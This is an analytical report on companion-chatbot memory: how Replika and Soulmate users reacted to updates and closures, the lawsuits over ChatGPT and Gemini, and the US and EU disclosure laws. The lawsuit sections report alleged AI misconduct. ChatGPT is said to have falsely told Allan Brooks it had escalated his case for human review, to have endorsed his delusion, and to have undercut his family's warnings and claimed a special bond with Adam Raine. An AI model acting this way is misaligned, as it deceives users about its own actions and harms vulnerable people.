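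A change in a chatbot's personality can hurt users even when their chat history is intact. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu, then restored it for paying customers. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study compared the update to an unwanted breakup. Another, writing about a companion that had changed, wanted its familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back. Saved conversations would not restore these on their own, although a new model could imitate them if it had enough examples.

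*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes using a survey, 13 interviews, and 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Participants found changes by AI companies more disruptive than the opinions of friends, the public or their own online community. In response, they wrote instructions telling the chatbot how to behave, or moved their companion to another service.

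The survey illustrates how hard it is to find suitable participants. It drew 502 responses, but the researchers kept only 43 after removing spam and implausible answers. Many spam respondents gave their companion's name as ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, which suggested that they had no relationship with a companion chatbot.

### The Replika change of February 2023

The best-documented case mainly concerns a feature that Replika removed. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had joined in before now answered "let's change the subject". Users described feeling rejected and heartbroken, and the moderators of their forum posted links to suicide prevention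 services. In late March, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from the weeks before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after. Software classified the mood of each post and searched for expressions that suggest a mental health problem, such as "I feel alone".

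| Posts in Replika communities | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts that mention a mental health problem | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. This makes it very likely that the removal of erotic role-play changed the mood of the forum, though De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of comparison cannot establish cause. It is less clear how far users' mental health deteriorated. The change brought many more posts, and some may have come from people who were already unwell but had not written about it before.

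The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad. Sadness was explicit in 65 of them, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the user's Replika. So the software was often wrong about individual posts, but many users did describe a bereavement.

Their attachment helps explain the reaction. In a separate survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 101 Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though less close than to a family member. In a second survey, 120 others expected to mourn losing their Replika more than losing a favourite app, brand or car, but less than losing a pet. Both surveys recruited from Replika's online communities, so they probably over-represent the most devoted users.

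Users complained that their companions had changed in personality as well as refusing sex. Some of these complaints came from people with free accounts, who had never had the erotic feature. None of this shows that people were mourning lost memories, because a companion can seem unfamiliar even if it remembers every conversation.

In a follow-up experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. In one version, the companion became cold and rejected attempts to spend time together, but otherwise thought and acted as before. Users' ratings of how much they would mourn it averaged 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 when the update changed nothing. The average for the cold version fell to 39 if the company let users restore the original companion.

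That scenario involved no forgetting, so people expect to mourn a change in a chatbot's personality even when their history survives. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought changes in someone's morality or personality threatened that person's identity more than changes in memory did. A company that preserves every conversation may therefore still upset its users if it changes the model.

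Even an improvement can have this effect. In another experiment, 302 users imagined updates to their companion. Expected mourning was 14 when the update changed nothing, 21 when it made the companion better at understanding language and staying on topic, and 40 when the companion could also talk to thousands more people and be in love with hundreds of them. People may misjudge how they would feel, but these predictions suggest that a company should not assume users will welcome a better memory system if their companion seems different afterwards.

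### Closures and attempts to rebuild a companion

The companion app Soulmate shut down later in 2023, and its characters and their history were lost. According to Scientific American, users learned that the app was in trouble a few days before they lost access. Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, noticed the discussion online, obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours and questioned 58 users in the days before and after the closure.

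Most users experienced the loss as a death, either literal or metaphorical. The Syracuse University iSchool reports that a few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Some described anxiety and trouble sleeping. Banks's study is unusual because it questioned people during the closure instead of months later. However, users lost everything at once, so the study cannot show how much of their grief was for the shared history. People who did not care about the closure also had little reason to answer questions about it.

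Most participants coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another service, often with the companion's help. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) explains why this made sense to users, drawing on posts from five Reddit communities. Many people treated the companion as separate from the software that ran it, and they accused companies of wiping its memories as though the companion were the victim. This view implied that the companion could be moved, so users exported chat logs, character descriptions and summaries of what they called its essence.

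One user repeatedly fed archives of old conversations and letters into a chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to the cycle. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that people who think a loss is reversible keep trying to repair it, while those who accept it as final tend to look back and move on. Their evidence is mixed, because a table in the paper lists repeated attempts at repair as the typical response even to a loss that users saw as permanent.

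The study also shows why such posts are a poor basis for estimating how common loss is. The researchers hand-coded 500 random posts and judged that 10% concerned the end or disruption of a relationship with a companion, but the language model they used to search the whole collection flagged 28%. They wanted a broad search, removed irrelevant posts by hand afterwards, and based their account on a close reading of about 800 posts.

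Rebuilding a companion from old records can also introduce new errors. Like a memory system, a user who summarises two years of conversation has to decide what to keep, and may leave out a correction or forget to mark a scene as fiction. The new service then makes its own notes from that summary. The restored companion might greet Hannah warmly and in the right voice but still make a mistake, such as asking how Ruth likes Bristol. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study doubted that a copy would be enough, because a recreated character would not feel like the same companion.

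The most recent closures were in China. *Sixth Tone* reports that rules banning services that induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships took effect there on 15 July 2026. Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features the same day. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before permanently deleting them on 15 October. The two apps' servers are not connected, so a character's history with a user may not have moved automatically.

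## Lawsuits and individual cases involving memory

Lawsuits can reveal more about a chatbot's memory than forum posts, because a family's lawyers often have the user's chat logs and a court can order the company to produce its records. But a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains one side's allegations, and lawyers choose which messages to quote. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone by June 2026.

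Plaintiffs in five cases, four against OpenAI and one against Google, say the chatbot's memory was part of what went wrong. Most allege that it used what it remembered about the user to deepen his emotional attachment to it. They seldom complain that it forgot the user or invented something about him.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their law firm, Edelson, contains two allegations about memory.

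Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT used memory to keep him engaged. The feature was on by default, and he left it on. They allege that GPT-4o, the model he was using, built a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" of him. Some of the messages they quote show the chatbot presenting its knowledge of Adam as a reason to trust it. When he said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, and claimed that it had seen "the darkest thoughts, the fear, the tenderness".

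His parents also allege that ChatGPT failed to act on his earlier messages when doing so might have protected him. They argue that any reasonable system would have treated months of messages about suicide as an emergency. They allege that ChatGPT treated each new exchange as innocent because OpenAI had instructed the model to assume the best of users.

Both allegations could be true, because software can retrieve a boy's tastes and fears to make a reply feel personal without using his history to judge whether he is in danger.

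The complaint contains little direct evidence of a psychiatric profile. The paragraphs describing it quote OpenAI's promotional language but none of the entries ChatGPT had stored. The expanded memory also cannot explain the months of earlier conversations, because OpenAI launched it on 10 April 2025, the day before Adam died. Until then, he would have had the older, more limited version.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expresses sympathy for the family and argues that the original complaint quoted selectively from chats that need more context. The company gave the transcripts to the court under seal. It says its response to the lawsuit includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". The statement does not mention memory.

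### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain pi in simple terms. According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf, he then spent more than 300 hours with the chatbot in 21 days. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments, and he contacted the US National Security Agency and other organisations to warn them. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him.

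Brooks alleges that ChatGPT used memories from earlier conversations to write follow-up questions that kept him talking, and that memory "magnifies invalid thinking and cognitive distortions". But his complaint is weak evidence of what ChatGPT stored about him. At one point it defines memory as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which is unrelated to storing notes about a user. Its list of what ChatGPT recorded, from core principles to aesthetic preferences, matches the list in the Raine complaint almost word for word, so the list seems to describe how the lawyers believe the feature works, not what either user's memory contained.

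The lawyers also point to a 24 May message in which ChatGPT recounted that Brooks had been skipping meals and calling security agencies. They present this as stored information, but if Brooks had mentioned these things earlier in the same conversation, the model could have read them in its context window without any memory system.

In another exchange, Brooks wrote that his brother thought he was manic. ChatGPT answered that someone who "wasn't here for the whole process" might well think so, and assured him that every claim had come from "testable, repeatable logic". If ChatGPT had made up the successful tests, as the complaint implies, that assurance was a false account of their work together. The reply also gave Brooks a reason to dismiss his brother's warning.

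After Brooks stopped believing in the discovery, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversations to OpenAI. It wrote that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later that it had submitted several critical flags for human review. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since confirmed that users cannot trigger a human review in this way. Brooks also emailed the company, but another distressed user might have relied on ChatGPT and waited for help.

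The complaint quotes an OpenAI support agent who told Brooks that his experience went "beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and revealed a critical failure in the company's safeguards. Harrison Dupré reports that, in response to the lawsuits generally, OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, defended its safety work and said that its newer models are less sycophantic.

### Austin Gordon and Stein-Erik Soelberg

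The case of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in 2025, is the clearest example of a chatbot using details from earlier conversations. His family alleges that GPT-4o's expanded memory stored and reused information about him to "create deeper intimacy". In its last conversation with him, ChatGPT helped him turn a favourite childhood book into what the lawsuit calls a "suicide lullaby". Harrison Dupré reports that, in the chat logs, it referred to earlier conversations about his childhood and interests as it did so.

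ChatGPT's memory seems to have worked, and to have made a dangerous reply more personal. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it got the details wrong. In a response quoted by CBS News, OpenAI says it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's replies in sensitive moments with help from mental health clinicians. Harrison Dupré describes the lawsuit as ongoing.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her heirs sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). Soelberg's own estate filed a separate federal lawsuit that December.

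In Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, the estate's lawyers allege that ChatGPT combined memory with sycophancy, accumulating Soelberg's ideas, building on them and agreeing with them relentlessly. They say it first confirmed his suspicions and later proposed new delusions. When he asked for a clinical evaluation, they say, it put his "Delusion Risk Score" near zero. The announcement gives no example of a stored memory reappearing in a later conversation, so the role of memory is harder to judge here than in Gordon's case.

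OpenAI reportedly responded to the federal suit with the procedural argument that the case was too similar to one already before a state court. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument in April 2026 and allowed the suit to proceed, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the state case focuses on the killing of Adams and the federal case on Soelberg's suicide.

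### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, started using Google's Gemini for routine tasks in August 2025 and died by suicide on 2 October. His father alleges that the chatbot drew him into a series of violent "missions" and then encouraged his death. In *Florida family sues Google after AI chatbot allegedly coached suicide*, the father's lawyer, Jay Edelson, whose firm also represents the Raines, says the chats "went haywire" exactly when Gemini gained persistent memory and more sophisticated dialogue.

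Edelson describes two changes, but there were others. The Decoder reports that the escalation began after Gavalas activated Gemini's live voice mode and upgraded to the new Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The upgrade included a feature that detects and responds to emotion in a user's voice. The timing therefore cannot show whether memory, the voice features or the new model led to the escalation.

Gavalas's father sued Google in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). Google says that Gemini made clear it was an AI and repeatedly referred Gavalas to crisis hotlines. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026), the case was in its early stages in April, and Google had not yet filed an answer.

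### What the courts have decided

None of the court decisions so far appears to rule on whether a memory feature makes a chatbot defective, or whether one contributed to a user's death or delusions.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 California lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) names both Raine and Brooks. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the cases share questions of law and fact, and that a single court will handle the work before trial. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits that it expected to join the coordinated cases, two of them on behalf of people who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis.

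An earlier case against Character.AI will probably not resolve the question either. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (Tech Justice Law, 2025) reports that in May 2025 a judge let her claims proceed, including the claim that the model behind the chatbots was a defective product. Character.AI has since settled with the family. Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that companies give chatbots a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

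Newer lawsuits use similar wording. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI stored a man's words and built a "psychiatric profile" of him while he was manic. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation in nearly the same words, but the repetition adds no evidence for it. To test the allegation, a court would need the entries OpenAI stored about each user and a record of which ones the software placed in the context window before each harmful reply.

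Memory's role is less obvious in the lawsuits brought by American states. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* lists allegations about dangerous medical advice, encouragement of self-harm or violence, delusions and emotional dependence, but none about memory. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character.AI, which quotes chatbot replies that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. Those replies would be dangerous even if the chatbot had stored nothing about the user.

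### How memory could sustain a delusion

The Brooks complaint describes memory as creating a "gradually escalating reinforcement effect". In practice, this could happen in three steps:

1. A user mentions a suspicion or a grand idea, and the chatbot agrees with it.
2. The software stores the idea and retrieves it in a later conversation, where the chatbot treats it as established.
3. The user expected a fresh opinion, so she takes the agreement as confirmation. She develops the idea further, and the new version goes into memory too.

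Without memory, a new conversation would interrupt this process unless the user explained the idea again and the chatbot agreed again. The mechanism is plausible because the memory systems tested in MIST often kept a user's belief but dropped the objections to it.

Brooks's recovery is consistent with that explanation. He described his discovery to Gemini, which had not taken part in the weeks of encouragement, and it replied that the chance he was right was "approaching 0%". But because Gemini was a different model and the conversation was new, his experience cannot show whether ChatGPT would have given the same answer with its memory switched off.

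Press accounts link the problem more directly to the memory update of April 2025. Harrison Dupré spoke to a man whose wife came to believe she had found powerful spiritual beings inside ChatGPT. When he compared notes with another husband in a similar situation, they realised that both marriages had begun to fall apart after the update. Others told Harrison Dupré that the chatbot had suddenly felt like a close friend who really knew them, and some later saw this intimacy as manipulative.

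One of her interviewees was Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine learning researcher who had grown up in an abusive religious community and later left religion. He had told ChatGPT about his upbringing, and during a roughly six-month obsession, the chatbot took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful parts of his childhood. "I gave it so much context to grab from," he said. His account does not suggest that the chatbot misremembered what he had told it.

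Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, has suggested a milder version of the same effect. She told the Wall Street Journal that heavy personalisation could confirm the stories people tell about themselves and "make them sound more real".

Clinical evidence is limited. The Brooks complaint cites case reports of people with no history of delusions who had a first episode after intense chatbot use. Case reports can show that an episode followed chatbot use, but not that the chatbot caused it. To show that memory played a role, a study would also have to compare users who had it switched on with similar users who did not.

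### Other explanations

The documents in these cases contain evidence for several other explanations:

| Case | The user's earlier state | Amount of use | Other features of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | He told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since about the age of 11 | 3.7 hours a day on average by March 2025 | OpenAI had allegedly loosened its rules on self-harm |
| Brooks | No sign or diagnosis of mental illness, according to his lawyers | More than 300 hours in 21 days | OpenAI had released an unusually sycophantic update in late April |
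| Gordon | He had discussed his mental health struggles with ChatGPT | Extensive emotional conversations | His family also blames sycophancy and humanlike design |
| Soelberg | His mental health had worsened from 2018 | Hundreds of hours over several months | His estate also blames sycophancy |
| Gavalas | He first used Gemini for ordinary tasks | About two months | Voice features and a new model arrived at about the same time |

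Earlier illness or distress could explain some of what happened to Raine, Gordon and Soelberg. It may also help explain the case of Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. But the chatbot's memory could still have contributed in these cases. Someone prone to paranoia might be more likely to believe a chatbot that repeats their suspicion from last month as fact. Brooks's case is the hardest to explain by earlier illness or distress, if his lawyers are right that he had no earlier illness.

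Long sessions explain more of his case, and their effects don't require a chatbot to remember anything between conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Edelson cites OpenAI's own test results, in which GPT-4o's success rate on requests for self-harm instructions fell from 100% for single questions to 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The Brooks complaint also cites research linking the risk of delusions to long, uninterrupted use.

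An independent investigator ran OpenAI's safety software on one of Brooks's conversations, which included more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The software flagged 83% of those messages for excessive validation and more than 85% for unwavering agreement. Sycophancy could therefore also have helped a delusion grow within that single conversation, with ChatGPT using only the context window.

OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory on 10 April 2025 and released the sycophantic update later that month. Brooks's crisis began in May, after both changes, so the effects of memory and sycophancy cannot be separated by timing alone. OpenAI withdrew the update, but Brooks's lawyers argue that this did not prevent his crisis, so ChatGPT may have remained too agreeable.

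Coincidence probably explains some of the stories. Tech Justice Law cites an OpenAI estimate that about 560,000 users a week, or 0.07% of the total, show signs of mania, psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts. With numbers this large, many crises would begin within weeks of any update, whatever it changed. The two husbands had also found each other because both were losing their wives to ChatGPT, so their matching dates are less surprising than they seemed.

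Memory is more likely to have worsened some of these crises than to have caused them alone. In Gordon's case, there is good evidence that ChatGPT reused personal details, but it does not establish that he would have lived if the chatbot had not retained them. Replaying a user's conversations with the same model, with and without the stored memories, would at least show how much the memories changed its replies.

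### The kinds of error involved

Most of these allegations concern accurate memory used badly, so they do not fit any of the four memory errors. ChatGPT apparently remembered Gordon's childhood correctly, and Nicholls recognised his own past in what it wrote.

The Raines' claim that ChatGPT failed to act on months of warnings describes an omission. ChatGPT said that Brooks's claims had all come from repeatable tests, which resembles false recall if it was referring to earlier conversations and the tests had not taken place. Its promise to report itself was a false statement about its own actions, not about anything Brooks had told it. Soelberg's near-zero risk score was over-inference, since a chatbot had no sound basis for declaring him free of delusions. None of the five cases clearly depends on a stale memory.

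The lack of a clear case about a chatbot inventing a past conversation is weak evidence that such inventions are rare or harmless. Lawyers usually need a serious injury and a record that connects it to the product. A user who is hurt when a chatbot invents a past conversation about her sister's funeral has little reason to sue, and if she believes the invention, she won't know that anything went wrong.

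## What the law requires companies to disclose

Under most rules in force in December 2026, companies have to tell users only that they are talking to a machine. None of the laws in this table currently makes a company publish an error rate for its chatbot's memory. A user who believes a memory that her chatbot invented has no reason to complain or sue, but rules that made companies explain what every chatbot remembers and how often it gets it wrong could still protect her.

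| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the company must tell people | Provision on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companions | In force | That they are not communicating with a human | Retaining past interactions is part of the definition |
| California, SB 243 | In force | That the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could think it was | None |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | In force | That the chatbot is AI and not human | None, but an optional defence requires work on accuracy |
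| Illinois, AI therapy | In force | That a therapist wants to use AI on a recorded session | None |
| New York, unsafe features for minors | Starts 1 January 2027 | No notice, because the law bans features instead | Bans the use of personal information from earlier sessions |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly starts 1 July 2027 | How the company protects children, including its default settings | Memory is off by default for most children |
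| European Union, GDPR | In force | What data it holds about them, if they ask | Personal data in stored notes must be accurate |
| European Union, AI Act | Duty in force since August 2026 | That they are interacting with AI | None |

### State laws already in force

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares 12 American state laws on companion chatbots. All 12 require a notice that the chatbot is not human, and all require companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services. As of September 2026, only the New York, California and Hawaii laws were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027.

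New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Fenwick's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The statutory text in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by retaining information on earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Because the word "and" joins these elements, the law may not cover a chatbot that never asks unprompted questions about emotions, or an app that advertises a memory but stores nothing.

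The definition depends on memory, but the notice does not mention it. Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026) reproduces the wording. When an interaction begins, an operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, though no more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the operator must tell them again at least every three hours. Hannah, the invented user whose sister Ruth has died, probably knows this already, but the notice would not warn her that the chatbot might describe a conversation that never took place.

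California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the law, a company must tell adults that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. The company must also publish its procedure for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, report each year how many times it referred users to crisis services. The law does not require any figures on memory. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Hannah could not sue under this law because inventing a memory does not violate it.

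Lawyers differ slightly on whether California's definition of a companion chatbot also depends on memory. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's definition, unlike New York's, does not mention retaining a user's history. It does require that the chatbot be able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, take this to mean that the chatbot can recall past interactions, and they expect the law to cover some general assistants as well as companion apps.

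The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before a user first gets access, again if the user returns after more than a week, and whenever the user asks. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the company presents them as able to help with mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe that they can. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation.

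The same law comes closer than the other three to asking for tests of memory, but only as the price of a legal defence. If Utah accuses a company of practising without a licence or of unprofessional conduct, the company can defend itself by showing that it filed a written policy with the state's consumer protection division and complied with it. Among other things, the company must:

- state what the chatbot can and cannot do, and explain how it makes sure that users understand this;
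- test, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot's output is no riskier to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist;
- arrange regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy;
- keep documents on the models and training data it used and on its continuing efforts to ensure accuracy and reliability.

The legal text does not mention memory. A careful company would treat false recall as one of the chatbot's limitations and test for it, but another might test only the advice it gives. A company that doesn't want the defence can ignore its conditions.

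Illinois restricts the service itself through its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the Illinois General Assembly lists as effective from 1 August 2025. The Act bars anyone from offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, but they may use it to prepare and maintain records, including therapy notes. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive a written explanation of the AI's purpose and consent to its use.

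The professional remains responsible for the software's output, so a therapist whose notes wrongly recorded that Ruth was alive would have to answer for the mistake. Nobody has a comparable duty to check a companion app's notes. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and this exemption may cover chatbots that companies sell as friends or coaches.

### New limits on memory for minors

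Two state laws passed in 2026 regulate chatbot memory directly, mainly to protect users under 18. Both limit when a chatbot may remember information, but neither requires that information to be accurate.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Adam's Law on 10 September. The Senate had passed it by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author. The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines persistent conversational memory as "a companion chatbot's incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations". From 1 July 2027, companies must switch this off by default for children, and only a parent can switch it on. For users aged 16 and 17, a company may leave it on if it has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from using memory to prolong earlier conversations on risky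 topics.

Companies that admit children must also publish a safety policy that describes, in general terms, how they comply with the rules on default settings. A parent reading it would learn whether an app's memory is on by default, but not how often the app makes memory errors when memory is on.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to understand a child because they have a special or unique relationship, an impression that memory creates. ChatGPT allegedly suggested that it knew a side of Adam Raine that his brother had never seen, which looks like a claim of this kind.

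An earlier version of the bill included an "ephemeral mode" that would permanently delete conversations within 48 hours, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. That version also defined memory to include any "analysis" of earlier conversations, which would clearly have covered a guess about a child's character. The final definition mentions only the conversations, although the rules for older teenagers refer separately to "durable profiles".

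The law also requires independent audits, the first by 2029. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including many that make specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032. There may also be a gap in protection for known minors, because the new law removes SB 243's requirement to send them reminders every three hours on 1 January 2027, but the requirements that replace it start six months later.

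New York's second law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists 12 kinds of unsafe feature, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. Another is using information about a user's health, well-being or personal life that the chatbot acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

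This law is broader than New York's first one. It applies to any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, which appears to include ChatGPT unless an exemption applies. A company may offer the listed features only to users whose age it has checked, and it cannot take their word that they are adults. If Hannah lived in New York and refused an age check, her chatbot could not use what she had told it about Ruth's death, even though she is an adult.

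California's definition of memory excludes information necessary for a child's safety, but New York's ban has no such exception. A literal reading of the ban would prevent a chatbot from using a child's mention of suicide when the child returned the next day. Adam Raine's parents complain of much the same failure to use what a child had said earlier. The law lets New York's attorney general write regulations, which could settle the question before a court has to.

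### When "remembers everything you share" is deceptive

A false advertisement about memory can be illegal even where no statute mentions memory. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices throughout the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces it and explained its test in its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception. Suppose that an app advertises that it "remembers everything you share". The FTC would take three steps:

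1. It would ask what the advertisement tells a reasonable customer. "Everything" suggests every name, date and event. The law tolerates boasts that nobody could measure, known as puffery, and this probably protects the description of Nomi as having "a soul". It is much less likely to protect a claim that a tester can check.
2. It would ask whether the claim is likely to mislead. A tester could tell the app 50 facts and ask about them a month later. If the app missed a dozen, the claim would be false. The FTC would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A help page admitting that the app only "usually" remembers would be a poor defence, because fine print cannot normally rescue a misleading headline.
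3. It would ask whether the claim matters to customers' decisions. The FTC presumes that express claims do, and a company that charges extra for better memory would find it hard to argue otherwise.

A company can also break the law before anyone has shown that its claim is false. Under the FTC's 1984 policy on substantiation, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The amount of evidence required depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, so claims about a support chatbot should need more than claims about a shopping assistant. Developers who had never tested their app's memory would lack a reasonable basis for claims about it, even if the memory later proved excellent. If the advertisement cited a figure, such as 95% recall, the company would need tests that support that figure.

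The FTC has applied this rule to AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general text. Its order prohibits Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. Exaggerating a chatbot's recall rate would be a similar case.

This body of law has a large gap, however, because it does not require a company to make any claims. Silence about errors is deceptive only if it makes something else the company has communicated misleading. A cautious company could therefore replace "remembers everything you share" with "gets to know you" and publish no figures, which would leave its customers less informed and give the FTC less to test.

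It is also unclear whether the law covers a chatbot that writes "You told me about the funeral" when the user did not. One false sentence to one customer is hardly an advertisement, and the FTC would have difficulty showing that it affected a purchase. The FTC would have a better case if the chatbot routinely told users that it never forgot anything, because that describes the product. It could also call repeated false recall an unfair practice, but it would have to show substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits did not outweigh. There is still little evidence that false recall causes injury.

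States have similar consumer protection laws, and many let customers sue, which the federal act does not. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on such laws. Levy reports that they alleged the company had hurt children and deceived adults.

### What the FTC has done so far

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used its power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect a company of breaking the law. The inquiry focused on children and teenagers. The FTC asked how the companies tested and monitored for harm, and how they informed users and parents about the chatbots' capabilities and risks. The answers might show whether any of the companies measures false recall, but the FTC does not appear to have published its findings by December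 2026.

A newer FTC investigation could have legal consequences. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency has confirmed it. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026) adds that it concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts, but that neither CBS nor ABC News described the specific conduct. The investigation may not involve memory. In July, the FTC also consulted on a policy for AI systems that provide answers, but PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a concern with political bias, not with what a chatbot remembers about its user.

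In January 2025, three advocacy groups (the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode) filed the best-known request for FTC action on a companion app, a complaint about Replika. They alleged that the company had made unsupported claims about health benefits, used testimonials from people who did not exist and designed the app to encourage dependence. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) puts the complaint at 67 pages. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC does not have to act on it. The FTC does not appear to have announced any action, so it has neither found against Replika nor publicly cleared it.

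### Correcting a false memory in Europe

The GDPR gives European users a right to have a false memory corrected, which American law mostly lacks. It applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. Ruth is dead, so the GDPR no longer protects her data, but a note in Hannah's profile about Ruth's death is also information about Hannah.

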